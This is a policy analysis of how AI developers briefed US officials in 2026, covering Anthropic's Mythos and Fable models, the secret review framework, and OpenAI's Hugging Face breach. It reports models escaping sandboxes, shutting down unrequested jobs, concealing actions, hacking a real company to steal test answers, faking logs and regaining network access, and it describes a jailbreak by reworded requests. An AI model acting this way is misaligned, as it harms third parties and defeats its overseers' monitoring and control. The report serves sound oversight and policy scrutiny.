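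The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes some of the incidents. An earlier version of the model escaped a restricted test environment and posted about its success on public websites. In another case, a user asked the model to end one evaluation job and it shut down others too. Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal workings and found signs of concealment and strategic manipulation during some of these incidents.

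Anthropic considered Mythos its best-aligned model so far, but also the one that "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk", as quoted in *Section 4a*, an online summary of the card. A more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

Officials who heard only about hacking would have had little reason to question Anthropic's own controls. Such questions are pressing because, according to the system card, Mythos was so reliable that Anthropic's staff had come to use it widely, often with more freedom to act and less human involvement than earlier models. An official would want to know what the model could access inside the company and who was monitoring it.

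Anthropic published the details of the misbehavior, so none of this shows that it hid the misbehavior from the government. But a busy cabinet secretary is more likely to remember a phone call than to read a long technical document, so what the call covers still matters.

### From warnings to a review

Mythos changed the administration's policy. In the following weeks the White House drafted an order on testing advanced models, and officials described their early plans to executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, Axios reported. The companies that had supplied the warnings thus had an early chance to comment on the response. One dispute was over the length of the review. A May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump rejected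 that draft and on June 2 signed a version with 30 days.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to create a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, then decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model qualifies and let the government examine it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Developers would help choose those partners. Under one clause, these provisions cannot be read to authorize compulsory licensing.

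Testing a model is better than hearing about it in a private briefing, but the order provides only for tests of cyber capability, such as whether a model can hack into a bank. It does not instruct testers to check whether a model deceives its developer. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a broader shift from AI safety, which includes alignment, to security against outside threats such as cyberattacks. It also warns that a voluntary review will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, and that a government store of sensitive details about models could attract attackers.

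Within the month, officials asked for more than the order provided. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that the White House Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. An unnamed source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

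Neither office can order a company to hold back a product, but the Commerce Department had just shown with Anthropic that it could force a model offline. On June 24, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed GPT-5.6 with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

OpenAI complied and launched a limited preview on June 26. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the company's explanation that it had "previewed our plans and the models' capabilities" to the government. As with Mythos, the company's public description of the briefing covered capabilities but did not mention misbehavior. Altman called the restriction "bad news" and told staff in a memo that it was "not our preferred long term model". The administration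 approved a broad release by July 8.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that OpenAI agreed with Anthropic's fate in mind. That is plausible, but it does not explain why OpenAI was briefing officials in the first place, since Axios's source said the company had begun working with the administration on the release before Anthropic's models went offline. OpenAI probably began talking to officials for the ordinary reasons, then found that briefing them early had become riskier. An official who knows about a model before launch can ask the company to delay it.

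### The August framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it would not reveal the contents (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials presented the final text to invited companies, which also included Meta and Nvidia (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026). Officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies have had to rely largely on memory, sources told Axios.

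Outsiders know about the framework mainly from unnamed people familiar with that meeting. The table compares their accounts, as Axios and Nolan reported them, with the text of the June order.

| | June order | August framework, as sources described it |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capability | Closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, with neither term clearly defined |
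| Stage of review | Developers may ask about models still in development | Models as close to public release as possible |
| Access | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model | Up to 30 days, with secure storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' use |
| Officials involved | The NSA director decides which models are covered, after consulting others | Various officials, with no single office in charge |
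| Incidents | No reporting process | No process for public reports |

Closed models are those whose weights the developer keeps to itself. Open models, which anyone can download and run, fall outside the framework.

The preference for nearly finished models means that officials test something close to what customers will use, but they may never see earlier versions. Earlier versions of Mythos were the ones that had apparently concealed their actions. Nolan, however, took the limits on employees to mean that a company's own staff would have restricted use of the model during the review. If so, the framework would affect internal use, which many earlier proposals for AI rules had neglected and which can expose a company to its model's misbehavior before any customer has access.

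The lack of a process for reporting incidents publicly became more noticeable after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face. Such a process would have covered real-world harm that a model causes before its release, when the framework's review takes place. It is unclear from the published accounts whether companies must report such incidents to the government privately. If they don't have to, officials will still learn of them mainly when a company chooses to call.

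### The argument over secrecy

The administration has said little to defend keeping the framework private. The June order classifies the cyber test and the threshold for coverage, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

A columnist at Semafor made a better case for the framework, arguing that its real use is to give the government early knowledge of what is coming. Knowing about a model's hacking abilities early can help with both attack and defense, and a government would want to keep that knowledge private anyway. The columnist also doubted that anyone can yet certify a model as safe, so the public is not missing a proven safety test. There is also a practical argument for hiding the threshold, because a developer who knew it exactly could train a model to score just below it.

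These arguments justify keeping test results and methods secret, but they justify hiding the procedure much less. Telling a company which office to contact, how long the review lasts and who may see its model would teach it nothing useful about hacking. The Semafor columnist conceded that the government does not use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars, and that using them for AI does not inspire confidence.

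Some in the industry feared that companies would not volunteer for a review they knew too little about, people familiar with the August meeting told Semafor. That would defeat the purpose of a voluntary scheme. Smaller developers and those that release open models worried that customers would come to prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval, according to Nolan. Some were also unsure whether they could submit their own models. Being left out may also help them, since they face fewer demands than their larger rivals.

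Other critics objected to the power the arrangement gives officials. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico it was an "almost vibes-based system" for deciding which models to approve (quoted in PYMNTS). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the voluntary program had become compulsory preapproval in practice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made much the same complaint about the August framework.

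The Center for American Progress argues that without public rules, a president could give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other, or hold back one company's product while letting a competitor's go ahead. Both cases are hypothetical, and the Center has no evidence that either has happened. But secrecy creates a risk of favoritism, because a company treated worse than its rival would have no published standard to cite.

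Pressure to publish the framework grew in the autumn. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September 9 a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the White House to release it. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the records under FOIA and sued for them. The government sent 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they disclosed the policy only "very partly".

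The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed unanswered basic questions, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. No report of the framework's publication had appeared by early December. It is unclear whether the White House's separate agreement with six companies on outside auditors changed the framework or only added to it.

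## Briefings about another company's model

Anthropic gave the spring briefings on its own model, Mythos Preview. In June 2026, Amazon told officials about a flaw in Anthropic's next models, and about a day later the Commerce Department forced those models offline. No other third-party warning is known to have had such a large effect. Unnamed sources in the administration and at the companies have given reporters conflicting accounts of how the warning came about and how officials handled it.

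### The launch and the warning

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of vetted organizations for defensive security work. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

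Accounts differ on how firmly the government had backed the release. Anthropic says it had explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). People close to the matter told the Financial Times that Commerce Department agencies had tested and approved Fable days earlier (the story ran in The Irish Times as *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*). A source close to the company said only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and nobody had objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

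Within two days of the launch, Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak. They reworded their requests and got Fable to point out software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. In one case, it also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to *The week that changed AI*, Fortune's reconstruction of the episode (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Amazon's response then went beyond an ordinary bug report.

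Amazon also told the government. Published accounts of that conversation differ, including Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

| Account | When | How it came about | What Amazon raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune (Herrera and Nolan) | Thursday, June 11 | Chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned it on a scheduled White House call about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day | The Fable jailbreak, and concern about the hacking abilities of all frontier models |
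| Axios | Thursday night | Amazon called officials to share an urgent report | A jailbreak that opened up parts of Mythos and threatened national security |
| Politico | Thursday | Amazon was answering a request for feedback from the administration | A way around the model's guardrails |
| Financial Times (The Irish Times) | Friday, June 12 | Not stated | The jailbreak, and broader concerns about frontier models |

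Fortune's version makes the warning look almost accidental, while Axios describes a deliberate alarm. Fortune's account is kinder to Amazon and came from two sources familiar with the company. Politico's "request for feedback" may refer only to the officials' suggestion that Jassy speak to Bessent, or it may mean that the government had asked Amazon to examine Fable beforehand. In the second case, Amazon was acting more as a consultant than as a volunteer. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Mythos*, found it unclear whether Amazon had run its tests at the White House's request. Amazon said only that governments often "seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that it does not share the details.

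Axios also reported that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, but it did not name the companies or describe what they said. Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026) similarly described Jassy as "among tech leaders" who had raised concerns. Herrera and Nolan mention only Jassy's calls.

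### Friday, June 12

In the morning, Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and others met to decide what to do. Bessent joined remotely on his way to Houston. They then tried to reach Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Administration sources told Politico they had heard that Amodei was at a wellness retreat. An Anthropic spokesperson called that claim "absolutely false". A person close to the company said that officials first asked for Amodei around noon and had him on the phone within 75 minutes.

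An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unspecified "national security threat". According to Fortune, officials demanded that Anthropic either fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models.

In the afternoon, Amodei joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Politico's administration sources. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information, but did not agree to pull the model. Bessent called this a "bad decision". At President Trump's direction, Lutnick told Amodei that a letter imposing export controls was coming, a US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*.

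Anthropic said it received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Fortune put the time at just after 5 p.m. and Axios at about 5:30. Anthropic now needed a license to provide either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had cut off everyone. Amodei called Lutnick that night to point out that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick answered that this was the goal, according to the official cited by Axios.

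The two sides still disagree about whether Anthropic had a real choice. A senior White House official told Politico the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic said there was no begging or asking, only a deadline. The times support part of each account. A 90-minute deadline set at 1 p.m. would have expired at 2:30, almost three hours before the letter arrived, so officials let their deadline pass. But another official told Axios that the hours of talks took place early on Friday, which is hard to reconcile with a first request for Amodei around noon.

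### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic's statement that night said the jailbreak had found "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" that other public models could find without any bypass. On June 30 the company reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8 had all found the same flaws. It also said that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code exploiting one of them. The June 12 statement had not mentioned that code.

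Anthropic had also shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a member of a Commerce Department advisory committee. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explained that the researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They needed several manual steps to turn Fable's answers into working test scripts. Moussouris concluded that Fable had done ordinary defensive work that every capable model can do, and that any attempt to block such work would make the model worse for defenders.

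Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, organized an open letter asking the administration to reverse the restrictions. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported just over 40 signatories on June 14, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 two days later. The signatories said that rival models, older Anthropic models and Chinese models could do the same things, and that losing Fable would hurt defenders more than attackers. Stamos told Axios that Fable could produce a "proof of concept" for a flaw, which can help an attacker or a defender, but that only the Mythos models could turn one into a fully autonomous attack.

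The long list of signatories is weaker evidence than it looks. Moussouris wrote that her fellow signatories had not yet read Amazon's report and that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had. The others could speak with authority about what AI models can do in general and what defenders need, but not about what Amazon had found.

Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking capabilities. One told Politico that they had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". A US official later told Axios that the government had also conducted its own tests. None of the published accounts gives the results, so it is unclear what the officials had proof of. Anthropic accepted that the technique worked. The dispute was over whether it gave users anything dangerous that they could not get elsewhere.

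Anthropic and its defenders judged the jailbreak by what it had produced so far. Officials seem to have been more worried about the model behind the safeguards. One told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. On that view, a small hole in Fable's safeguards mattered because a larger one might expose Mythos's full abilities. Anthropic replied that it had deliberately set its filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon's technique had reached only into that margin. Testers could settle this by trying to extend the technique to a full attack. If the government has tried this, it has not published the result.

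### How access came back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, CAISI and the NSA found the company's early changes insufficient and asked for more.

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable but came back first, presumably because the government could approve its users one by one. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned to the public the next day.

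Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, so Moussouris was right that a fix would have a drawback for defenders. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, CAISI's praise applies to the old safeguards, which were in place when the government forced Fable offline.

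Commerce dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. These include giving officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and dedicating staff and computing power to joint research. Anthropic also promised to "notify appropriate government counterparts" quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It named no office, deadline or penalty, so this still falls short of formal reporting.

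Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposal has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort an attacker needs to make use of it
- how easily someone could find or obtain the technique

Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right, but it would probably score high on the last because the technique was simple. With such a scale, Jassy could have given Bessent a rating along with the finding.

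### A decision by private letter

Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler, whose Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls, testified at a House hearing in July that the June 12 decision had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). The bureau had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review license applications but do not have to approve these letters. Other parts of the government were involved, as Friday's calls show, but no other department had to record its agreement or objections.

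Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the reports when asked about Jassy. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said, but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When pressed on who had done the evaluation, Kessler pointed to CAISI. This doesn't explain why agencies in the same department had reportedly approved Fable only days earlier. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, criticized the government for disabling, within 24 hours of a "corporate complaint", a model it had already reviewed.

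Officials may have had other reasons. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with it. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable's launch. In that account, which Herrera and Nolan summarize, Anthropic had upset officials by adding about 50 organizations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved for access to Mythos. Gizmodo reminded readers that Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns the Post. If the Post's account is right, Amazon's warning may have prompted a step that some officials already wanted. Kessler's answer could then be true even if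 no letter would have gone out that Friday without the call.

The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and Anthropic said that officials had offered only "verbal evidence". The company could respond on the substance because it had seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order. No rule gave it a right of reply, and if Amazon had gone only to the government, Anthropic might have had nothing to test or rebut.

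On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Representative Liccardo's office (2026) published. They asked what evidence Commerce had relied on, whether rival models had the same capability, and whether officials had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem. They also questioned the legal basis, which they understood to be a rule on foreign military intelligence. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because the powers it cites were not designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

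On August 3, five Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand wrote to six senior officials, including Lutnick, Bessent and Wiles. They accepted that the administration may have been responding to real security concerns, but warned that even justified interventions can do harm when the process is "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable", partly because customers may turn to Chinese models that seem more dependable (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026). They asked how an affected company can offer technical evidence or appeal, how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability, and how the administration keeps records when it informally tells a company to change a model. None of the offices immediately responded to CyberScoop's request for comment (*Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks*).

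None of the senators' nine questions directly addressed the warning, so even full answers might not reveal whether anyone took notes of Jassy's call, or how officials check what one company tells them about another.

### Amazon's interests

Amazon stood to lose a great deal from Anthropic's troubles. It had invested at least $13 billion in the company, according to Herrera and Nolan. Fortune (2026) reported that an April filing valued part of Amazon's stake at about $74 billion, and that Anthropic's valuation had more than doubled since the one used in the filing. Anthropic had also committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that the shutdown affected Amazon's own customers, because its cloud business sells access to Anthropic's models.

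Amazon also had interests that pointed the other way. It develops its own AI models, called Nova, which compete with Anthropic's for some customers. It runs computer systems for many businesses and public agencies, so a wave of AI-assisted attacks could seriously harm it. It also has government contracts, which give it reasons to stay on good terms with officials.

The public record does not show which of these interests, if any, influenced Jassy. Some of what Amazon reportedly did is hard to reconcile with a plan to hurt Anthropic. It told Anthropic about the flaw, and Jassy told Bessent that the concern extended to other companies' models. Afterwards Amazon helped review the evidence and joined the work on the severity scale. But Herrera and Nolan wrote that Jassy would almost certainly have known about Anthropic's bad relations with the administration, though they found it unclear whether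 he expected export controls. One Amazon engineer told them that employees were joking that their company had "snitched".

### Is an outsider's warning more trustworthy?

A third-party warning arguably deserves more weight than a developer's own account. Developers lose money when officials learn about faults in their models, so they have a reason to play the faults down that outsiders don't share. If outsiders can test the model properly and officials can check their claims, their account should be more reliable, and more reliable still if several of them agree.

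The Fable case gives some support to the idea that developers play down faults, since Anthropic's first statement left out the exploit code. Amazon did not share Anthropic's incentives, but it had its own as both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor. Its investment made its warning more credible, because the warning went against its financial interest, but its position as a competitor made the warning less credible. Bessent had no way to work out which mattered more.

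Amazon was clearly able to test the model, and its central claim, that the bypass worked, was correct. Anthropic built a filter to stop the bypass. It is harder for an outsider to judge how serious the flaw was, because that depends partly on how well the developer monitors users and what its other safeguards would catch. Amazon could compare Fable with other models, and Moussouris wrote that the researchers had also tried Opus, but it is not known whether Jassy passed any such comparison on to Bessent. Outsiders can find jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities in a released model, but they will seldom see one deceive its developer during training or internal use.

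Officials had about a day to check the warning, which seems to have changed as it passed between them. Fortune's sources said that Jassy was worried about all frontier models, but the government restricted only Anthropic's. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said that another company had jailbroken Mythos, whereas Anthropic and Fortune described a jailbreak of Fable, the version open to the public. Politics may also have affected the checking. According to Kahn (2026) in Fortune, an unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice of reviewer had inflamed tensions.

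At least five other companies also called officials. If each had tested Fable separately and found a serious problem, their calls would strongly corroborate Amazon's report and make Anthropic's claim that the flaw was minor much harder to believe. But they may only have repeated what they had heard about Amazon's report, in which case their calls added no evidence.

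## Briefings after an incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Officials had to respond to something models had already done, whereas the briefings in the spring and June had been about what people might do with a model. OpenAI has since published a 38-page account of the breach, but the only public evidence of what anyone told the White House about it is a few sentences in news stories.

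### From the breach to the White House

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off the safeguards that normally stop the models from hacking, so that it could measure their full ability, but had confined them to a sandbox with no direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) explained that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages and used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke in with stolen credentials and further flaws, and took the answers from its database. Nobody had told them to attack a real company. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, took part, but a more capable research prototype did most of the work.

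| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in OpenAI's research environment get around its limits on internet access |
| June 27 | An alert leads staff to the agents' activity, but they let the test continue |
| July 5 | A second alert leads OpenAI to take the compromised software offline; testing resumes on July 7 |
| July 9–13 | Agents hack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent of unknown origin |
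| July 19 | A third alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the test |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
| July 23 | Reuters reports that Michael Kratsios has had a briefing |

Most of these dates come from a technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* gives Hugging Face's count of more than 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and 13. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's main systems to July 11 through 13.

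The government apparently heard about the attack from the victim before it heard from OpenAI. Hugging Face said on July 16 that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed its agents' hacking spree only after someone had notified the FBI, as Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) recounted. The FBI declined to comment, according to Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*

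### Who briefed Kratsios?

The published accounts contain three statements about contact between OpenAI and the government, none of which identifies the person who briefed Kratsios.

- A person familiar with the situation said that OpenAI had briefed the Trump administration before its public announcement. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own* (2026) did not name this person or the officials who received the briefing.
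- A White House official confirmed Kratsios's briefing to Reuters, but Rozen's story gives no date for it.
- An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

OpenAI may have called Kratsios before July 21, which would fit these statements well. It may instead have called a different office, and Kratsios may have heard only about the public announcement.

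OpenAI says that it found evidence of its agents' involvement on July 20 and published the next day, so any advance briefing about its responsibility for the breach must have taken place on one of those two days. Officials therefore had at most a day's notice, compared with a week or more for Mythos Preview.

Selective disclosure means choosing which true findings to share in order to influence the listener. Whether OpenAI did this here depends on what it told officials but not everyone else, or what it left out. For example, if OpenAI told Kratsios about earlier warning signs that it kept from the public, it gave him an advantage over Congress and the agents' other victims. Outsiders cannot tell whether it told him about any such signs.

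The announcement was short and accurate, but it omitted a lot. OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the alert on July 19, but by then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days and Hugging Face had already written about it. The announcement did not mention the alerts of June 27 and July 5. OpenAI may not yet have grasped their importance, since according to its technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time how the agents were communicating. Even so, an official who heard the same account on July 21 would have thought that OpenAI's monitoring had worked better than it had. It is unclear whether anyone later gave Kratsios a fuller account.

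### Altman's visit

Sam Altman had another chance to brief officials the following week. According to Tolomia's *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang are heading to Capitol Hill* (2026), he was due to preview OpenAI's next models in Washington, answer lawmakers' concerns about cybersecurity, and meet Bessent and Lutnick. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that his main topic with the administration was the abilities of the company's unreleased Astra models. Nobody has published an account of what he said about the breach in those meetings.

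Axios had reported that Altman was pushing for the quick release of Astra and that Astra was the model that had hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denied this on July 28 in an update to its announcement, saying that no model planned for release had taken part and that the prototype was for internal research only.

The August technical report added that on July 19 agents running on another internal model found signing keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to part of OpenAI's own network. That model came from the same family as Astra, but OpenAI stressed that it was a distinct model with different later training, and that this activity did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face.

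The July denial was therefore accurate. But a Commerce secretary deciding how quickly Astra should reach the public would have wanted to know that a related model had just broken into its developer's systems. Altman may have told Lutnick about the break-in. If he did not, Lutnick could have read about it in the technical report roughly four weeks later.

### How others sought the same facts

Members of Congress had to request a briefing in writing. Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, asked Altman for one in a July 31 letter that House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published. It is unclear whether OpenAI gave the briefing. Like a call to a White House adviser, such a briefing is voluntary and may leave no public record, but it lets members of both parties hear the same account and question it.

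Twenty-nine House Democrats led by Greg Casar sent Altman a letter on August 10 with 23 questions and a request that OpenAI release its logs (Office of Representative Greg Casar, 2026). They asked whether OpenAI had shared information about the breach with law enforcement or any government agency. They also asked how often OpenAI's agents had exceeded their authority in the past year, and how many of those events it had disclosed to the government, affected companies or the public.

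Casar's group wrote to House Speaker Mike Johnson the same day to request a hearing where the heads of leading AI companies would testify. Gizmodo's *House Democrats Want Tech CEOs to Testify Under Oath* pointed out that Johnson cannot issue subpoenas, because that power belongs to committees. The Democrats were in the minority, so they could not call a hearing without Republican help.

OpenAI answered Casar on August 31, a week late. It referred him to its technical report, a conference talk and the findings of outside investigators, but did not hand over the logs. It also said that it was building automated systems to shut down misbehaving models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). Casar (2026) replied, "Your response names none," referring to agencies that OpenAI had told about the breach. A company spokesperson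 had told Bloomberg in July that OpenAI was in touch with the authorities, but six weeks later the company did not identify them to the 29 members of Congress who had asked.

Casar set a new deadline of September 15, and senators began pressing OpenAI before then. On September 9, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, demanded records and accused OpenAI of dictating the terms of the outside investigation (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, 2026). The next day, Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened a formal inquiry with 16 questions to be answered by October 1. He also requested internal documents and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report, according to Axios.

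A third senator, the Democrat Chris Van Hollen, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they would need to judge its models' risks, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). His request would have sent the information to specialists rather than politicians. OpenAI responded to the senators that day with a general statement that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. It is unclear whether OpenAI later met Casar's or Hawley's deadline.

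State officials used legal tools that individual members of Congress lack. In early August, fifteen attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve every record of the breach, including any notes its agent had left for "future versions of itself" about escaping the company's controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). The demand would presumably also cover OpenAI's notes of any calls to the White House, so the states may eventually see the company's record of a briefing for which no government record is known. By September, 42 attorneys general had opened a broader investigation, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

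Others asked officials to investigate for themselves instead of relying on OpenAI's account, whether public or private. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* described a letter that leaders of AI policy, safety and research groups sent to the administration around the end of July. They wanted an independent investigation, with outside auditors, into how the breach happened and whether the existing ways of reporting such events were adequate. Public Citizen made a similar request to lawmakers on July 31 in *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026).

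### What the outside investigators saw

OpenAI worked with two outside nonprofits that study risks from advanced AI, METR and Redwood Research, which published their findings on August 26. They reported that about 1,200 agents had found an improvised message board on OpenAI's systems and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents faked records of their actions or tried to alter the logs, and none alerted a human. OpenAI's July announcement did not include any of these findings.

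Casar's letter says that the investigators had six days of supervised access, did not see all of the models' output, and could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13. That period excluded the first escapes onto the internet in May and the break-in on OpenAI's own network on July 19. The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had allowed access to data on only one week. The two descriptions may refer to different kinds of data, but nobody has publicly reconciled them.

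Mission Local reported that the investigators also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked, how serious its security failures were, or how well it had investigated and fixed them. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, praised their work but said it had barely addressed "OpenAI's organizational failures", including what the company knew and when. According to CyberScoop, Hawley complained that the investigators "had limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed it.

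In OpenAI's defense, no law required it to admit any investigators, and those it admitted disclosed the restrictions along with their results. Readers can therefore see which questions nobody independent has examined. Officials who are briefed privately don't get such a list. But the restrictions excluded what matters most to an official deciding whether to believe OpenAI's next assurance, which is how the company handled the alerts of June and early July. The only detailed account of that is OpenAI's own.

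### Which reporting laws applied

California's SB 53 was the only American reporting law in force. Three of its four incident categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the agents caused none of these. Only the fourth category, which covers models that deceive their developers, could have applied.

Soon after the breach became public, legal researchers Arnold and Llerena (2026) assessed it against this fourth category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and concluded that reporting was arguably not required. At the time, there was no public evidence that the agents had tried to hide their actions. The finding that the agents faked records and tampered with logs now makes deception much easier to show.

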